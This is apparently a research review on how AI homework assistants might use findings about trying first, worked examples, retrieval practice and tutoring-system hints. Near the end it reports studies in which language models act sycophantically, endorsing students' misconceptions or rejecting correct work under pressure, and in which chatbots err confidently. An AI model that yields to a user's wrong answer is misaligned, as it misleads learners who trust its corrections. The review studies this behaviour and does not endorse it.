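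The best evidence on whether unequal lessons explain the effect comes from two randomized experiments that Kapur published in 2014, which controlled the order more tightly. Some ninth-graders tried to solve a problem before the lesson, and others had the lesson first. Both groups learned to carry out the procedure well, but those who tried first understood the concept better and applied it better to new kinds of problems. These results make it hard to attribute the whole effect to unequal lessons, but two experiments on one mathematical topic don't show how large the effect of order is elsewhere. They also don't settle how trying first compares with studying a worked example, a problem shown with its full solution.

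Even if the objectors are right about much of the effect, the finding is useful to a designer. It would mean that pupils learn from the contrast between a wrong attempt and the right method, and an assistant that has collected an attempt can show them that contrast. A standard solution that ignores the pupil's wrong answer of 5/6 would waste much of the attempt's potential benefit. Tailoring the explanation to the wrong answer seems less necessary for facts, since the students in the pretesting experiments all read the same essay whatever they had guessed.

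### Delaying an answer and denying it

In all these experiments, the people who tried first later received the correct answer or a lesson that contained it. Richland and colleagues call the opportunity to restudy "crucial" and cite a study by Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger in which students answered old college-entrance questions without feedback. Students who did fairly well the first time improved on a later test. Undergraduates who did poorly gained nothing, and high-school students ended up worse off.

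How soon the answer must follow a wrong guess depends on the material. For word pairs, it must follow almost immediately. Hays, Kornell and Bjork (2012), in *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study*, found that the benefit disappeared if people had to guess at other pairs before seeing the correct word. For trivia, Kornell (2014) found that guessing still helped when the answer came 24 hours later. A meaningful question is probably easier to remember than a single word like "whale". An assistant that explains things is closer to the trivia case, so it doesn't have to reply within seconds of a wrong attempt, but these results don't suggest that a longer wait is better.

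These findings support an attempt-first assistant that gives a full explanation after one honest try. Researchers have begun to test that sequence with chatbots, and *Struggle First, Prompt Later* (Akgun and Toker, 2025) tested it with ChatGPT. The findings do not support an answer-withholding assistant, because a pupil who gives up halfway is left with a failed attempt and no correction, much like the weaker students in the study by Marsh and colleagues.

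## When do learners do better by studying the answer, and do the benefits reach reasoning?

Beginners often learn a multi-step method better by studying worked examples than by solving problems on their own. This advantage shrinks as they gain skill, and it can reverse. Recall practice can help people apply what they have learned and draw inferences from it, though less than it helps them remember the same facts. When people are learning to solve problems from worked examples, studies so far have found almost no benefit from recall practice.

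### Why beginners can learn more from a full solution

A worked example shows every step of the solution. An assistant that replies only "5/16" to the fractions problem hasn't provided one, and a pupil can't learn the method from the number alone.

The classic study is a 1985 paper on algebra by John Sweller and Graham Cooper. Some students practised only by solving equations. Others alternated between studying a solved equation and solving a similar one, and they generally learned more, though the examples replaced only part of their practice. According to Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples*, Sweller and Cooper drew on earlier ideas that expertise, in chess for instance, depends largely on learned patterns, and that searching for a solution can slow the learning of such patterns.

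*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 181 effect sizes from 55 studies of students from elementary school to higher education. Worked examples improved mathematics performance by g = 0.48 on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied examples did better than about 68% of the comparison group. The benefit was medium-sized both for students first learning a skill and for those practising it.

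Sweller's explanation, which grew into cognitive load theory, starts from the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. A beginner who doesn't know a method tends to compare the current state of the problem with the goal, look for a step that narrows the gap, and repeat. Likourezos and Kalyuga say this strategy, called means-ends analysis, places a heavy load on an inexperienced solver's working memory. In the fractions problem, the pupil has to notice that the denominators differ, find a common one, rewrite 1/2, and remember that a multiplication is still to come. They might reach 5/16 without noticing the pattern that would help next time, that fractions need a common denominator before they can be subtracted. Someone reading a worked example doesn't have to search for the next step and can attend to the pattern instead.

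The theory measures complexity by element interactivity, the number of pieces of information a learner has to consider together because they depend on one another. A list of 100 Spanish words is hard to learn but low in element interactivity, because a student can learn that *gato* means "cat" without knowing that *perro* means "dog". The fractions problem is much shorter but higher in element interactivity. The measure also depends on the learner. Solving a/b = c for a might involve a dozen interacting elements for someone new to algebra, while someone experienced recognizes the whole problem at once and knows the answer.

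Barbieri and colleagues also found that correct examples alone worked better than incorrect examples alone or a mix of the two. This seems to conflict with the idea that pupils learn by comparing a wrong attempt with the right method, although an error printed in an example may teach less than one the pupil has just made. Worked examples also helped less in studies that prompted students to explain the steps to themselves. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, designed their tutor on the view that students learn from a full solution only if they explain the reason for each step, and they cite another meta-analysis in which such prompts were useful. The studies with prompts may have differed from the others in other ways, so the prompts may not be why the examples helped less. Still, the result suggests that adding "Why does this step work?" to every line of a solution won't necessarily improve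 it.

The comparison group in worked-example studies typically solves problems with little or no guidance. Pupils who get good hints from tutoring software have more help than that, as do pupils in a productive-failure class, where a full lesson follows the attempt. The g of 0.48 is therefore evidence against leaving beginners to struggle alone, but it does not show that they should never try first.

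### How can the generation effect and the worked-example effect both be true?

People remember a word better when they produce it than when they read it, yet algebra students learn more when they read some of the solutions. In *The worked example effect, the generation effect, and element interactivity*, Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015) proposed that both effects are real but apply to different material, and they tested this in two geometry experiments.

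| Students | Simple material | Complex material |
|---|---|---|
| Less knowledge of geometry (first experiment) | Generating was better | Worked examples were better |
| More knowledge of geometry (second experiment) | Generating was better | Generating was better |

The bottom right cell shows why the theory defines complexity relative to the learner. Material that had many interacting parts for the first group had fewer for the second, because the second group already knew how some of them fitted together. These students could generate answers without overloading working memory, so they benefited from doing it.

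Psychologists call this change the expertise reversal effect. Help that improves a beginner's learning becomes useless or even harmful as the learner's knowledge grows. A likely reason is that a skilled learner who reads a full solution spends attention on steps they could have supplied, and misses the chance to practise supplying them. Robert Bjork's work on desirable difficulties led to a similar conclusion, that generating an answer helps only learners who know enough to succeed.

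This is good evidence that the better policy depends on the user, but it comes from one subject, and it compares two levels of knowledge across separate experiments, whose students may have differed in other ways. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2016), in *Relations between the worked example and generation effects*, gave the same explanation in a follow-up that varied guidance, complexity and expertise together. Year 6 pupils learning geometry also showed the crossover, with more guidance helping on complex material and less guidance helping on simple material.

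### Does recall practice stop working when material is complex?

The same reasoning might apply to retrieval practice. Tamara van Gog and John Sweller argued in 2015 that the testing effect shrinks as material becomes more complex and may disappear. If they are right, quizzing would suit vocabulary and dates but not much of what schools most want to teach.

Their evidence includes a 1914 study by a German researcher named Kühn, who found that reciting from memory beat rereading by a small margin for verse, by about twice as much for lists of words, and by more still for nonsense syllables. Arthur Gates found a similar pattern in 1917 using nonsense syllables and short biographies.

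Their main modern evidence is a set of eight experiments on learning from worked examples. University students learned to find faults in electrical circuits, vocational students learned to calculate probabilities, and schoolchildren learned to read bus timetables. After studying one or more examples, some learners studied further examples while others solved a practice problem. Solving the problem gave no reliable advantage on immediate or delayed tests. In two of the timetable experiments, the children who had only studied examples did better on an immediate test.

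Van Gog and Sweller also cite two sets of experiments with text. De Jonge and colleagues had students study about 1,000 words on black holes, one sentence at a time, and then either continue studying or fill in missing words. Filling the gaps had no benefit when the sentences were in their normal order, but it slowed forgetting when the researchers scrambled them. Tran and colleagues also used gap-filling as recall practice, with short sets of facts from which students would later have to draw conclusions. It didn't improve the conclusions in any of four experiments, though it improved memory for the facts in the last one.

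Van Gog and Sweller argue that recalling separate items encourages people to build connections between them. A coherent text or a worked solution already contains those connections, so recall adds less.

Karpicke and Aue (2015), in *The Testing Effect Is Alive and Well with Complex Materials*, reject both the evidence and the reasoning behind van Gog and Sweller's claim. They compare it to telling piano students that practice works only for simple pieces. They first object that van Gog and Sweller judged complexity without measuring it. Karpicke and Aue scored the texts with software that estimates how much the ideas in different sentences overlap. The black-hole text was at the 88th percentile, but texts about brakes (98th), pumps (93rd) and the human ear (95th) scored higher. Students had remembered more of all three after practising recall.

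They also point to studies that van Gog and Sweller left out. In 2009 Jason Chan gave students long texts either intact or with the sentences in random order, much as de Jonge and colleagues did. His questions required students to relate several ideas, and recall clearly helped a day later for both versions. Karpicke and Blunt's work on concept mapping included texts that listed facts and texts that described a connected process, and recall had large benefits for both. Larsen and colleagues had medical students practise recalling clinical knowledge, such as the symptoms that point to a particular disorder, and this improved their diagnoses of simulated patients six months later.

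Karpicke and Aue attribute the null results to the kind of recall practice used. Filling in one missing word doesn't require a student to think about how ideas fit together. In a 2011 study, Hinze and Wiley found that filling in gaps was no better than restudying, but writing out the material from memory was better. The worked-example experiments have a different weakness. Learners usually got the practice problem immediately after an example, so they could have solved it from what was still in mind, without recalling anything from an earlier occasion. The "heart – l_v_" experiment suggests that deliberately recalling an earlier occasion is what helps.

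The two sides even disagree about what the worked-example experiments found. Van Gog and colleagues pooled them and concluded that there was no effect. Karpicke and Aue note that the pooled estimate was d = 0.19, with a margin of error that barely included zero, and calculate that the data favour a small benefit over none by about four to one. Even if they are right, the benefit is well under half of the 0.50 that Rowland found for recall in general.

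Rawson (2015), in *The Status of the Testing Effect for Complex Materials*, also found van Gog and Sweller's conclusion unwarranted. Rawson still recommends practice tests for complex material, but calls for more research on when and why their benefits might be limited.

Karpicke and Aue have the stronger case on texts. Several experiments show that recall helps people learn connected explanations, so complexity alone doesn't cancel the testing effect. Their case is weaker on procedures. They measured overlap between sentences, but element interactivity also depends on what the reader knows, so their measurements don't test the theory directly. None of the worked-example experiments varied complexity while keeping everything else the same, so neither side has the decisive comparison. It remains unclear whether pupils learning to subtract fractions would gain more from solving a problem days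 later, with feedback, than from studying another example. This is the situation closest to an AI assistant helping with homework.

### Do the benefits carry over to new questions?

Most experiments on the testing effect use the same questions in practice and on the final test, but pupils need to solve problems that look different from the ones they practised. In *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, Pan and Rickard (2018) pooled 192 comparisons from 122 experiments, with 10,382 participants, nearly all young adults. Compared with seeing the material again without a test, recall practice improved performance on new questions by an average of d = 0.40 (95% CI 0.31 to 0.50). In the experiments that also repeated the original questions, the benefit on those was d = 0.68.

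The average of 0.40 combines very different tasks:

| What the final test required | Example | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| The same fact in another format | Multiple choice first, then a written answer | 0.58 |
| Another part of the same fact | Practise where Operation Overlord began, then say who led it | 0.06 |
| Other facts from the same text | Practise Prince Albert's nationality, then say where the Crimean War was | 0.16 |
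| Applying ideas or drawing inferences | Explain how lightning forms, then say how to make it less intense | 0.32 |
| Diagnosing or treating a similar patient | Practise resuscitation steps, then manage a patient with different details | About 0.6 |
| Solving new problems after studying worked examples | Practise finding one fault in a circuit, then find two | 0.05 |

The results in the second and third rows are both compatible with no benefit. Practising recall of where Overlord began doesn't reliably make someone better at recalling who led it, even though both facts were in the same sentence. So asking a user one question about an explanation won't reliably help them remember the rest of it.

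Pan and Rickard identify three conditions that make transfer more likely. The first is that the new question has the same answer as the practised one. For example, students might practise saying what the consistency of a measurement is called, and later be asked what a set of scales lacks if it gives three different weights for one stone. The answer to both questions is "reliability".

The second condition is elaborated retrieval practice, in which learners either recall more than the bare answer, for instance by explaining it in their own words, or get fuller feedback, such as an explanation or a chance to reread the text. Transfer was positive in 36 of the 40 comparisons with fuller feedback. Simply showing learners the correct answer didn't improve transfer overall. In studies of application and inference, it was associated with less transfer, but there were too few studies for a reliable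 estimate. An assistant that quizzes a user and replies "Correct answer: 5/16" may give enough feedback to help the user remember a fact, but it should also explain the method if the goal is transfer.

The third is success during practice. In the experiments that reported practice scores, the transfer effect rose by about 0.46 as the average score went from 19% correct, the lowest, to 98%, the highest. This is compatible with the finding that failed guesses help, because Pan and Rickard left out experiments in which people answered questions before studying. A low score in the remaining experiments meant that people had studied the material and couldn't recall it.

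The estimated transfer effect was 0.78 with the first two conditions and 0.21 with neither. Pan and Rickard also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. After one correction for this, the estimate with neither condition fell to about zero, but the amount each condition added changed little. The experiments being compared differed in many ways, so the results don't prove that each condition causes transfer, but all three are plausible causes.

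The conditions help explain conflicting results on inference. In Butler's *Repeated testing produces superior transfer of learning relative to repeated studying*, students read passages and then either restudied them or took repeated tests. A week later, the tested students were better at answering new questions that required inferences, including questions about other subjects. Butler had followed each practice attempt at a conceptual question with an explanation. Tran and colleagues gave students only the missing word as feedback and found no benefit for inference. Eglington and Kang also tested deduction, but they gave students the complete set of facts as feedback and did find a benefit. Tran and colleagues' own explanation for the difference from Butler's results is that some earlier transfer questions, including Butler's, repeated words from the original text that could have prompted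 the answer. Both explanations could be partly right.

How far retrieval practice can be trusted therefore depends on what the learner will have to do:

- **Recalling facts.** The evidence is strong, and the benefit survives a change in the format of the question. It doesn't spread dependably to neighbouring facts.
- **Applying a procedure.** Medical students who practised recalling a procedure were better at using it on similar patients. The effect is fairly large, but it comes from a handful of studies, and in some of them the practised and tested cases were nearly identical.
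- **Drawing inferences.** There is moderate evidence of a benefit from 17 papers. It seems to depend on explanations or other fuller feedback, and results on strict deduction from a set of facts are mixed.
- **Solving new problems.** The evidence is weak. After studying worked examples, people who solved practice problems did about as well on new ones as people who studied more examples. The practice in those studies came without feedback, so they are a poor guide to what happens when an assistant responds to each attempt.

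The pupil with the fractions homework is somewhere between the second and the last of these. If tomorrow's problem has the same form with different numbers, recalling the procedure should help. But if it is a word problem that doesn't mention subtraction, the pupil first has to recognize that the procedure applies, and little of this research shows that recall practice teaches this skill.

### Show solutions early, then ask for more

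These findings suggest that, for methods with several steps, an assistant should show full solutions early and ask the user to do more of the work as their skill grows. A pupil who has never subtracted fractions with different denominators would first see a full solution to (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The next problem could have only the common denominator filled in, and the one after that could come with no help. A few days later, the assistant could ask for 5/6 − 1/4, where both fractions need rewriting, and explain the method again if the pupil can't do it.

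Chen and colleagues' experiments support moving in this direction but don't show when to make each change. The user's age or school year would be a crude guide, because a problem's complexity depends on what the user already knows. The user's opinion of their own understanding may not be much better. Students and a teacher told Feng and colleagues that people often understand an example but then can't solve a variation of it, and the teacher judged understanding by whether a student could cope when the conditions changed. Having the user try the first step of a new problem would give the assistant similar information in less time.

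Single facts don't need this gradual approach. Guessing one places little load on working memory, so an assistant can ask for a guess from the start.

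## What did tutoring software before language models show about hints?

Tutoring programs gave hints in stages long before chatbots existed, and the last hint gave the answer. In experiments, these hints didn't reliably teach students more than showing them the answer or a full solution. Students could click straight through to the last hint, but doing so could still be useful, because students who spent longer thinking about that hint tended to learn more.

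### How a tutoring program gives help

An intelligent tutoring system is a program that checks each step of a student's work and offers help with the current one. The Cognitive Tutors, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, are among the best known, and hundreds of schools were using them by 2005. The geometry version shows a problem with an empty box for each step, such as finding an unknown angle of a polygon. The student can type an answer, look up a theorem in a glossary or ask for a hint.

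A tutor of this kind could show (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 with boxes for the common denominator, the two rewritten fractions, the difference and the product. The boxes are already a form of help, since they tell the pupil what the steps are. Suppose the pupil adds 8 and 2 and types 10 as the common denominator. The program marks this wrong at once, before the pupil carries the mistake into the subtraction. If the pupil then asks for help, the hints might run like this:

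1. You can subtract fractions only when their denominators are the same.
2. Look for a number that both 8 and 2 divide into.
3. Try the larger of the two denominators.
4. The common denominator is 8. Type 8 in the box.

The fourth is the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer to the current step, so the pupil only has to type it in. The subtraction and multiplication steps remain, and a pupil who wants the whole solution has to click through the hints for every box. Hint sequences are usually short. In one experiment with ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutoring system, they had three to five hints.

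### The assistance dilemma

Designers of tutoring software have to decide how much to tell students and when. Telling them early saves time and prevents long, fruitless searches, but it can leave them with nothing to produce themselves. If the software holds back, students have to do the work, and some will stay stuck. In 2007, researchers working on Cognitive Tutors named this tradeoff the "assistance dilemma" and called it a fundamental open problem in the science of instruction.

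Giving as little help as possible doesn't solve it, since beginners often learn a method better from worked examples than from solving problems alone. In three studies of a tutoring system, students who also received worked examples learned more efficiently than those who had only the tutor. The researchers concluded that a moderate amount of help works best, but they wanted a theory to predict which combinations would work. Without one, it is hard to tell how much help is moderate. For example, the third hint above is a small nudge for a pupil who half remembers the rule but may mean nothing to one who has never seen it.

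A hint sequence avoids some of the difficulty by letting students choose how much help they get. It works as intended only if they ask when they need help and stop once they have enough.

### Clicking through and guessing

Many students don't use hints that way. LearnLab's *Clicking through hints*, a reference page from a research centre on learning, describes students who press "next" too fast to read anything until they reach the bottom-out hint, then study it for a while and do what it says. Others guess systematically. In the fractions tutor, a student could type 2, 3, 4 and so on into the first box until the program accepted one. Researchers call both behaviours "gaming the system" because the student uses the program's help and feedback to get through the problem without working it out.

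Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, cite earlier work by Aleven and colleagues and by Walonoski and Heffernan in which abuse of help was associated with poorer learning. This kind of gaming may not have been the cause, since a pupil who is lost or bored may game more and also learn less for other reasons. Baker, Corbett and Koedinger had already suspected in 2004 that only some gaming is harmful, and built a detector meant to separate it from the rest.

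Use of the last, or bottom-out, hint was common among the 39 geometry students whose records Shih and colleagues analysed. The researchers dropped only two students for having fewer than five bottom-out hint requests. These requests were not necessarily gaming, since a student may reach the last hint after reading the others carefully.

Developers tried to discourage the behaviour. By 2005, Cognitive Tutors made students wait before seeing the bottom-out hint, because developers believed the wait would cut unnecessary requests and improve learning. Researchers who set out to study such waits at the time knew of no earlier test of that belief. A wait also delays students who are stuck as much as those who are clicking through the hints.

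Requiring more work after a mistake can also have a drawback. *When the Finish Line Moves* (2026) examined a digital mathematics program that could give students an extra practice problem as soon as they got one wrong. Students who received the extra problem did better on the next one than students whose teachers didn't use the feature, but they were less likely to finish the assignment. The study was observational, so the teachers who used the feature may have differed in other ways. Students may have stopped because the end of the assignment seemed to be getting further away.

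### Can the last hint work as a worked example?

A student who skips the general hints may just want to see how the step is done. Shih and colleagues proposed that a bottom-out hint can serve this student as a small worked example, if the student stops to explain it to themselves. The program had no record of whether students did this, but it logged the time of every action to a hundredth of a second. The researchers used those times to estimate how long each student spent thinking about bottom-out hints.

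The difficulty is that some of this thinking happens after the student has typed the answer, and so shows up in the record as time spent on the next step. They therefore added two estimates for each student:

time thinking about the hint = (time from hint to correct answer − typing time) + (time on the next step − usual time on a step).

The "usual time" comes from steps that follow one the student completed without a bottom-out hint, when there should be little left to reflect on. For example, suppose a student takes 9 seconds to enter the answer after seeing the last hint, including 1 second of typing, and then spends 12 seconds on the next step instead of the usual 7. The estimate is (9 − 1) + (12 − 7), or 13 seconds. The researchers used each student's median times so that a few long breaks (one gap lasted over 25 minutes) wouldn't distort the result.

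The records came from an earlier experiment in which about half of the students had to justify each correct answer by naming a theorem. For this group, the researchers could measure reflection more directly, by how long students spent on the justification. The table shows how strongly the time measures correlated with test scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Measure | Students | Test before practice | Test after practice | Learning gain |
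|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time thinking about bottom-out hints, no justification required | 18 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Time thinking about bottom-out hints, justification required | 19 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Total time on task, no justification required | 18 | −0.31 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

Students who thought longer about the last hint learned more, and the time they spent thinking about it predicted learning better than total working time did. The two groups gave similar results even though the researchers estimated the times differently, which is some reason to take the pattern seriously. But with 18 students, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to nearly 0.8.

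The thinking may also not have produced the learning. Careful students may read hints slowly and also learn more from everything else. Shih and colleagues point out that hint time was unrelated to scores on the first test, so it wasn't just a sign of prior knowledge. But many students scored near the bottom of that test, so it couldn't distinguish well between those who knew a little and those who knew nothing.

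The researchers also compared 15 students' hint times early in the course with their times overall. Students whose times had risen gained more, which fits the idea that stopping to think helps. These students had also tended to score higher on the first test, so they may have been better prepared from the start. Requiring students to name a theorem did not, on average, make them spend longer on the hints. A required explanation may not be enough to make people think about an answer they have just been given.

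Analyses of other tutoring systems have had more mixed results on whether general or bottom-out hints are more useful. Still, this work gives reason to doubt that every jump to the answer is misuse. A pupil who clicks straight to "Type 8 in the box" might just type 8 and move on, or might work out why 8 is right, in which case they may not need a hint the next time.

### Hints compared with simply giving the answer

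Finn and Metcalfe tested the value of hints more directly in 2010 by comparing two ways of following up a failed attempt at a general-knowledge question. Some people saw the correct answer and copied it. Others received it a few letters at a time until they could complete it themselves, and they remembered it better later.

Other experiments didn't find this advantage. In a 1968 study of geographical facts, learners who got spelling hints after an error remembered about as much as those who copied the answer. Kornell and colleagues found the same in 2015 and 2016 with word pairs. Their hints left out only a letter or two, as in "wine – vine__r", and nearly everyone could fill the gap. Completing such a word may take little more recall than copying it, so these experiments are a weak test of hints that make people think.

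In *Effects of Elaborate Feedback During Practice Tests*, Van den Broek, Segers and colleagues (2019) used more demanding hints and, unlike the earlier studies, fixed the total practice time. Hints take longer than answers, so students who get hints would otherwise spend more time practising the same number of items. In the first of three classroom experiments, 85 Dutch high-school students practised translating English words for 15 minutes with each kind of feedback. After an error, they either saw the translation for four seconds or saw its first and last letters and tried again. After a second error, they saw the translation. The other two experiments, with 90 and 88 students, used hints based on memory aids and on similar words in another language. An example of such a hint would be "think of *vest*" for the Latin *vestis* ("clothing").

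The kind of feedback made no difference to how many words students could later translate without help. In the first experiment, that test came a week after practice. Hints took up time that students would otherwise have spent on further repetitions, and they didn't reduce repeated errors. Hints did help when they were also available on the test, so students had apparently learned to recall the words only with the hint. The researchers had calculated that 70 students would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. Each experiment had more students than that, so they probably didn't miss a large benefit, but they could have missed a small one.

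For facts, then, giving a hint after a failed attempt seems reasonable, but not clearly better than giving the answer. A user with 15 minutes to learn vocabulary might learn just as much by seeing the answer and then seeing the word again soon.

Hints can help at more points in problems with several steps, but the results there are not much more favourable. *Scaffolding Problem Solving with Annotated, Worked-Out Examples to Promote Deep Learning* (Ringenberg and VanLehn, 2006) compared two versions of Andes, a tutor for college physics. When students asked for help, one version gave increasingly specific hints and the other showed a worked example with notes. The examples were at least as effective. According to LearnLab's *Ringenberg Examples-as-Help*, students who got examples also solved fewer practice problems and spent less time overall, though about the same time on each problem. Both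 groups did better than students who had done no homework problems, so the hints were still of some use.

ASSISTments offered another alternative to a list of hints. When a pupil got a problem wrong, the program could break it into smaller questions and ask them one at a time, which its developers called scaffolding. In experiments that compared scaffolding with showing the whole solution at once, pupils with low proficiency in mathematics learned more from scaffolding, while highly proficient pupils learned more from the whole solution. Scaffolding took longer, but for the less proficient pupils the extra learning was worth the time.

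This looks like the opposite of the expertise reversal effect, in which beginners need full solutions and skilled learners do better without them. But in step-by-step tutoring, the program chooses and checks each step, so pupils don't have to find a method alone and have little to hold in mind at once. A proficient pupil who has made one slip may only need to find it, and can do that quickly by scanning a solution, while a weaker pupil may read the same solution without following it. If this explanation is right, guided steps can serve a beginner at least as well as a finished solution. An assistant could also use the pupil's wrong answer to choose between the two, since someone who made an arithmetic slip in the last line probably doesn't need to go through every step again.

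### What these programs had that a general chatbot lacks

All these systems covered narrow subject matter. Developers chose the problems in advance, so the program had the right answer to each step stored and could mark a student's 10 as wrong by comparing it with the correct 8. Developers could also write a sequence of hints for each step and check that it led to the answer. A general chatbot has to work out the answer, the steps and the hints for whatever the user types. Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, add that learning tools built on general-purpose models are likely to give the answer away.

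Tutoring programs also kept a running estimate of what each student could do. Van den Broek and colleagues used a vocabulary program that estimated how easily each student could recall each word, based on the number, timing, speed and accuracy of earlier attempts. The program used these estimates to decide when to repeat a word and when to add new ones, and its normal settings aimed for about 70% correct answers. Cognitive Tutors chose problems to suit each student's performance. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues describe how such programs track students' behaviour in fine detail during ordinary lessons in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*. A chatbot that receives only the text of the fractions problem can't tell whether the pupil has never seen the method or has just solved the problem on paper.

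The older programs were much worse than language models at interpreting what students wrote. When the geometry tutor prompted students for a theorem, it accepted only an exact match with its stored answer. A pupil who typed "because 2 goes into 8" would have received no credit for understanding the step. A language model can respond to that sentence, and could prompt the pupil for a similar explanation after giving the answer.

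## Which findings should carry over to an assistant that can answer almost anything?

Most of the findings should carry over, because using a language model doesn't change how human memory works. But trying first helps only if the person wants to be able to do the task alone, makes a meaningful attempt, gets the correct answer afterwards and has a later use for it. Researchers arranged nearly all of these conditions in their experiments, but nobody does so for someone asking an assistant a question.

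### What the user wants

Producing words improved people's memory even when they expected no test, so the memory benefit doesn't depend on wanting to learn. Wanting to learn still matters, because someone who doesn't want a skill has little reason to try to learn it and little to gain from having it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, looked for signs of learning in 128,569 public chatbot conversations about coding and writing. In 32% of them, the user explicitly presented the conversation as a way to learn something. Most of these users probably just wanted the task done, though some may have wanted to learn without saying so, and homework may be different.

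An assistant can rarely tell whether a user needs the method or only the answer. A pupil and a cook could both type "(7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6", but only the pupil needs the method. The Learning Scientists, in *Unwanted Ease*, argue that AI help is so much easier than earlier shortcuts that people now have to ask what a task is for, such as whether homework is for grades or for practice. Handing work over is harmful when the person needed the practice, but it isn't harmful in itself.

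### Trying when the answer is one request away

People who guessed which word went with "whale" had eight seconds to do it and couldn't see the answer sooner. Someone using an assistant can ask for the answer at any moment, and if one assistant refuses, another will probably give it.

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, measured how often people take this route. Adults practised ten fraction problems with an assistant that suggested an approach and gave the full answer only on request. In the group given this assistant and no further intervention, 39% requested at least one full answer, and on average people did so on 18% of the problems. Among people who got no feedback on how they were using the assistant, those who requested the full answer to one problem also requested it for the next about 70% of the time.

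Easy access therefore didn't stop most people from trying. But they all knew an unaided test was coming, and the assistant didn't volunteer answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that even the small effort of asking may have kept requests down. An answer-first assistant removes that effort, so its users try the problem themselves only if they do it before typing.

In the conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, users explained, tested, revised or extended ideas in 4.9% of their messages. In the largest collection, the rate was about four times as high for coding as for writing. This may be because a program that fails gives people something to investigate, while they can accept a new paragraph without working out why it is better. These figures probably undercount attempts, since the logs don't show what people had tried on paper.

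A pupil can also get past a request for an attempt by typing "idk" or a random number. A language model can interpret what the user writes, so it can at least check for a real attempt. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models worked solutions to engineering problems with one planted error in each. The models identified the first wrong step in at least 90% of cases, though the solutions were tidy and the planted errors were of only two kinds. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) examined three models that graded work in a software engineering course and found that their feedback was weaker at diagnosing the nature of an error than its polish suggested.

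Diagnosing a person's mistake precisely may not make the explanation that follows much more useful. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) had 400 adults try to write equations and then gave them different kinds of feedback. Explaining the person's own mistake was not detectably better than giving a standard explanation. People did somewhat better when a tutor's questions gave them a chance to correct the mistake themselves. An assistant's ability to judge an attempt may therefore be most useful for choosing the next question.

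### Whether the answer that follows is right

A failed attempt helps when the correct answer follows, and the best models now supply that answer reliably for many school and introductory university subjects. Weaker models are less reliable. The 13 models that Apostolakis and colleagues tested solved between 64.5% and 97% of the original problems.

Asking the user for an attempt also creates a risk of sycophancy. Language models are prone to agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, and the assistant reads the user's answer before giving its own. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, found that older OpenAI models lost up to 15 percentage points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions when a student mentioned a wrong answer. The smallest model lost the most. The models had to reply with a single letter, with no room to work through the question, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary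 use.

Pressure from the user makes the problem worse. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, had simulated students defend a misconception with lines such as "my notes say I'm right". GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of their replies. That rate depends on how one distinguishes tact from giving in. Two AI judges often disagreed, and the researchers nearly always sided with the stricter one. Apostolakis and colleagues tested the reverse case, a student who insisted that correct work was wrong. The models rejected correct solutions to problems they had solved themselves, at rates from 1.6% to 50% depending on the model.

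An assistant might avoid some of these failures by solving the problem before it reads the attempt and checking its reply against that solution. Older tutoring programs had a similar safeguard in their stored answers.

People seldom notice when the correction is wrong. In *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025), 177 people learned statistics with a chatbot whose responses sometimes contained planted errors. Even with a textbook, a search engine and a small bonus for reporting problems, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Their accuracy on the affected practice problems was 25–30%, compared with 60–66% for people whose chatbot made no errors. The researchers chose how often the chatbot was wrong, so the study doesn't measure how common chatbot errors are.

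Fluent wording is part of the reason. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, note that most public chatbots sound confident even when they invent things. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people became worse at spotting wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that, of four kinds of support, explanations from a language model led to the highest accuracy on questions from the US law school admission test. They also helped people recover from the AI's mistakes most often, though only 47.5% of the time.

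### Later use

A memory experiment always ends with a test, but many questions to an assistant never come up again. Even pupils who will face an exam may not return to a problem soon. The tutor built by Feng and colleagues offered similar problems 93 times after showing a solution. Pupils opened the offer eight times and started four problems. One pupil said that just finishing the homework was hard enough. Pupils did save difficult problems for later, so they may have wanted the extra practice, but not right then.

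These pupils will have to use the method again in the exam, whether or not they practise before then. But an assistant that sees only one question cannot tell how often the user will need the method later.

### What the research predicts

The table sets out what should happen if the laboratory findings hold and users meet the conditions.

| Finding | Condition | Usually met? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
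| Trying first improves later memory | A meaningful attempt, then the correct answer | Sometimes; many users don't try | Attempts before answers raise later unaided scores |
| Failed attempts help when a correction follows | The user eventually sees the correct answer | Yes, unless the assistant withholds it or gets it wrong | Permanent withholding adds nothing over delay |
| Beginners learn complex methods better from worked examples | The assistant recognizes a beginner and shows the steps | Partly; it can show the steps but may not know who needs them | Novices on complex tasks need solutions |
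| Performance in practice can differ from learning | Trying is slower or less accurate than seeing the answer | Almost always | Gains are absent or reversed during practice |
| Learners mistake ease for learning | Trying feels harder than reading an answer | Often, but less so if help leads to success | Users underrate the method |
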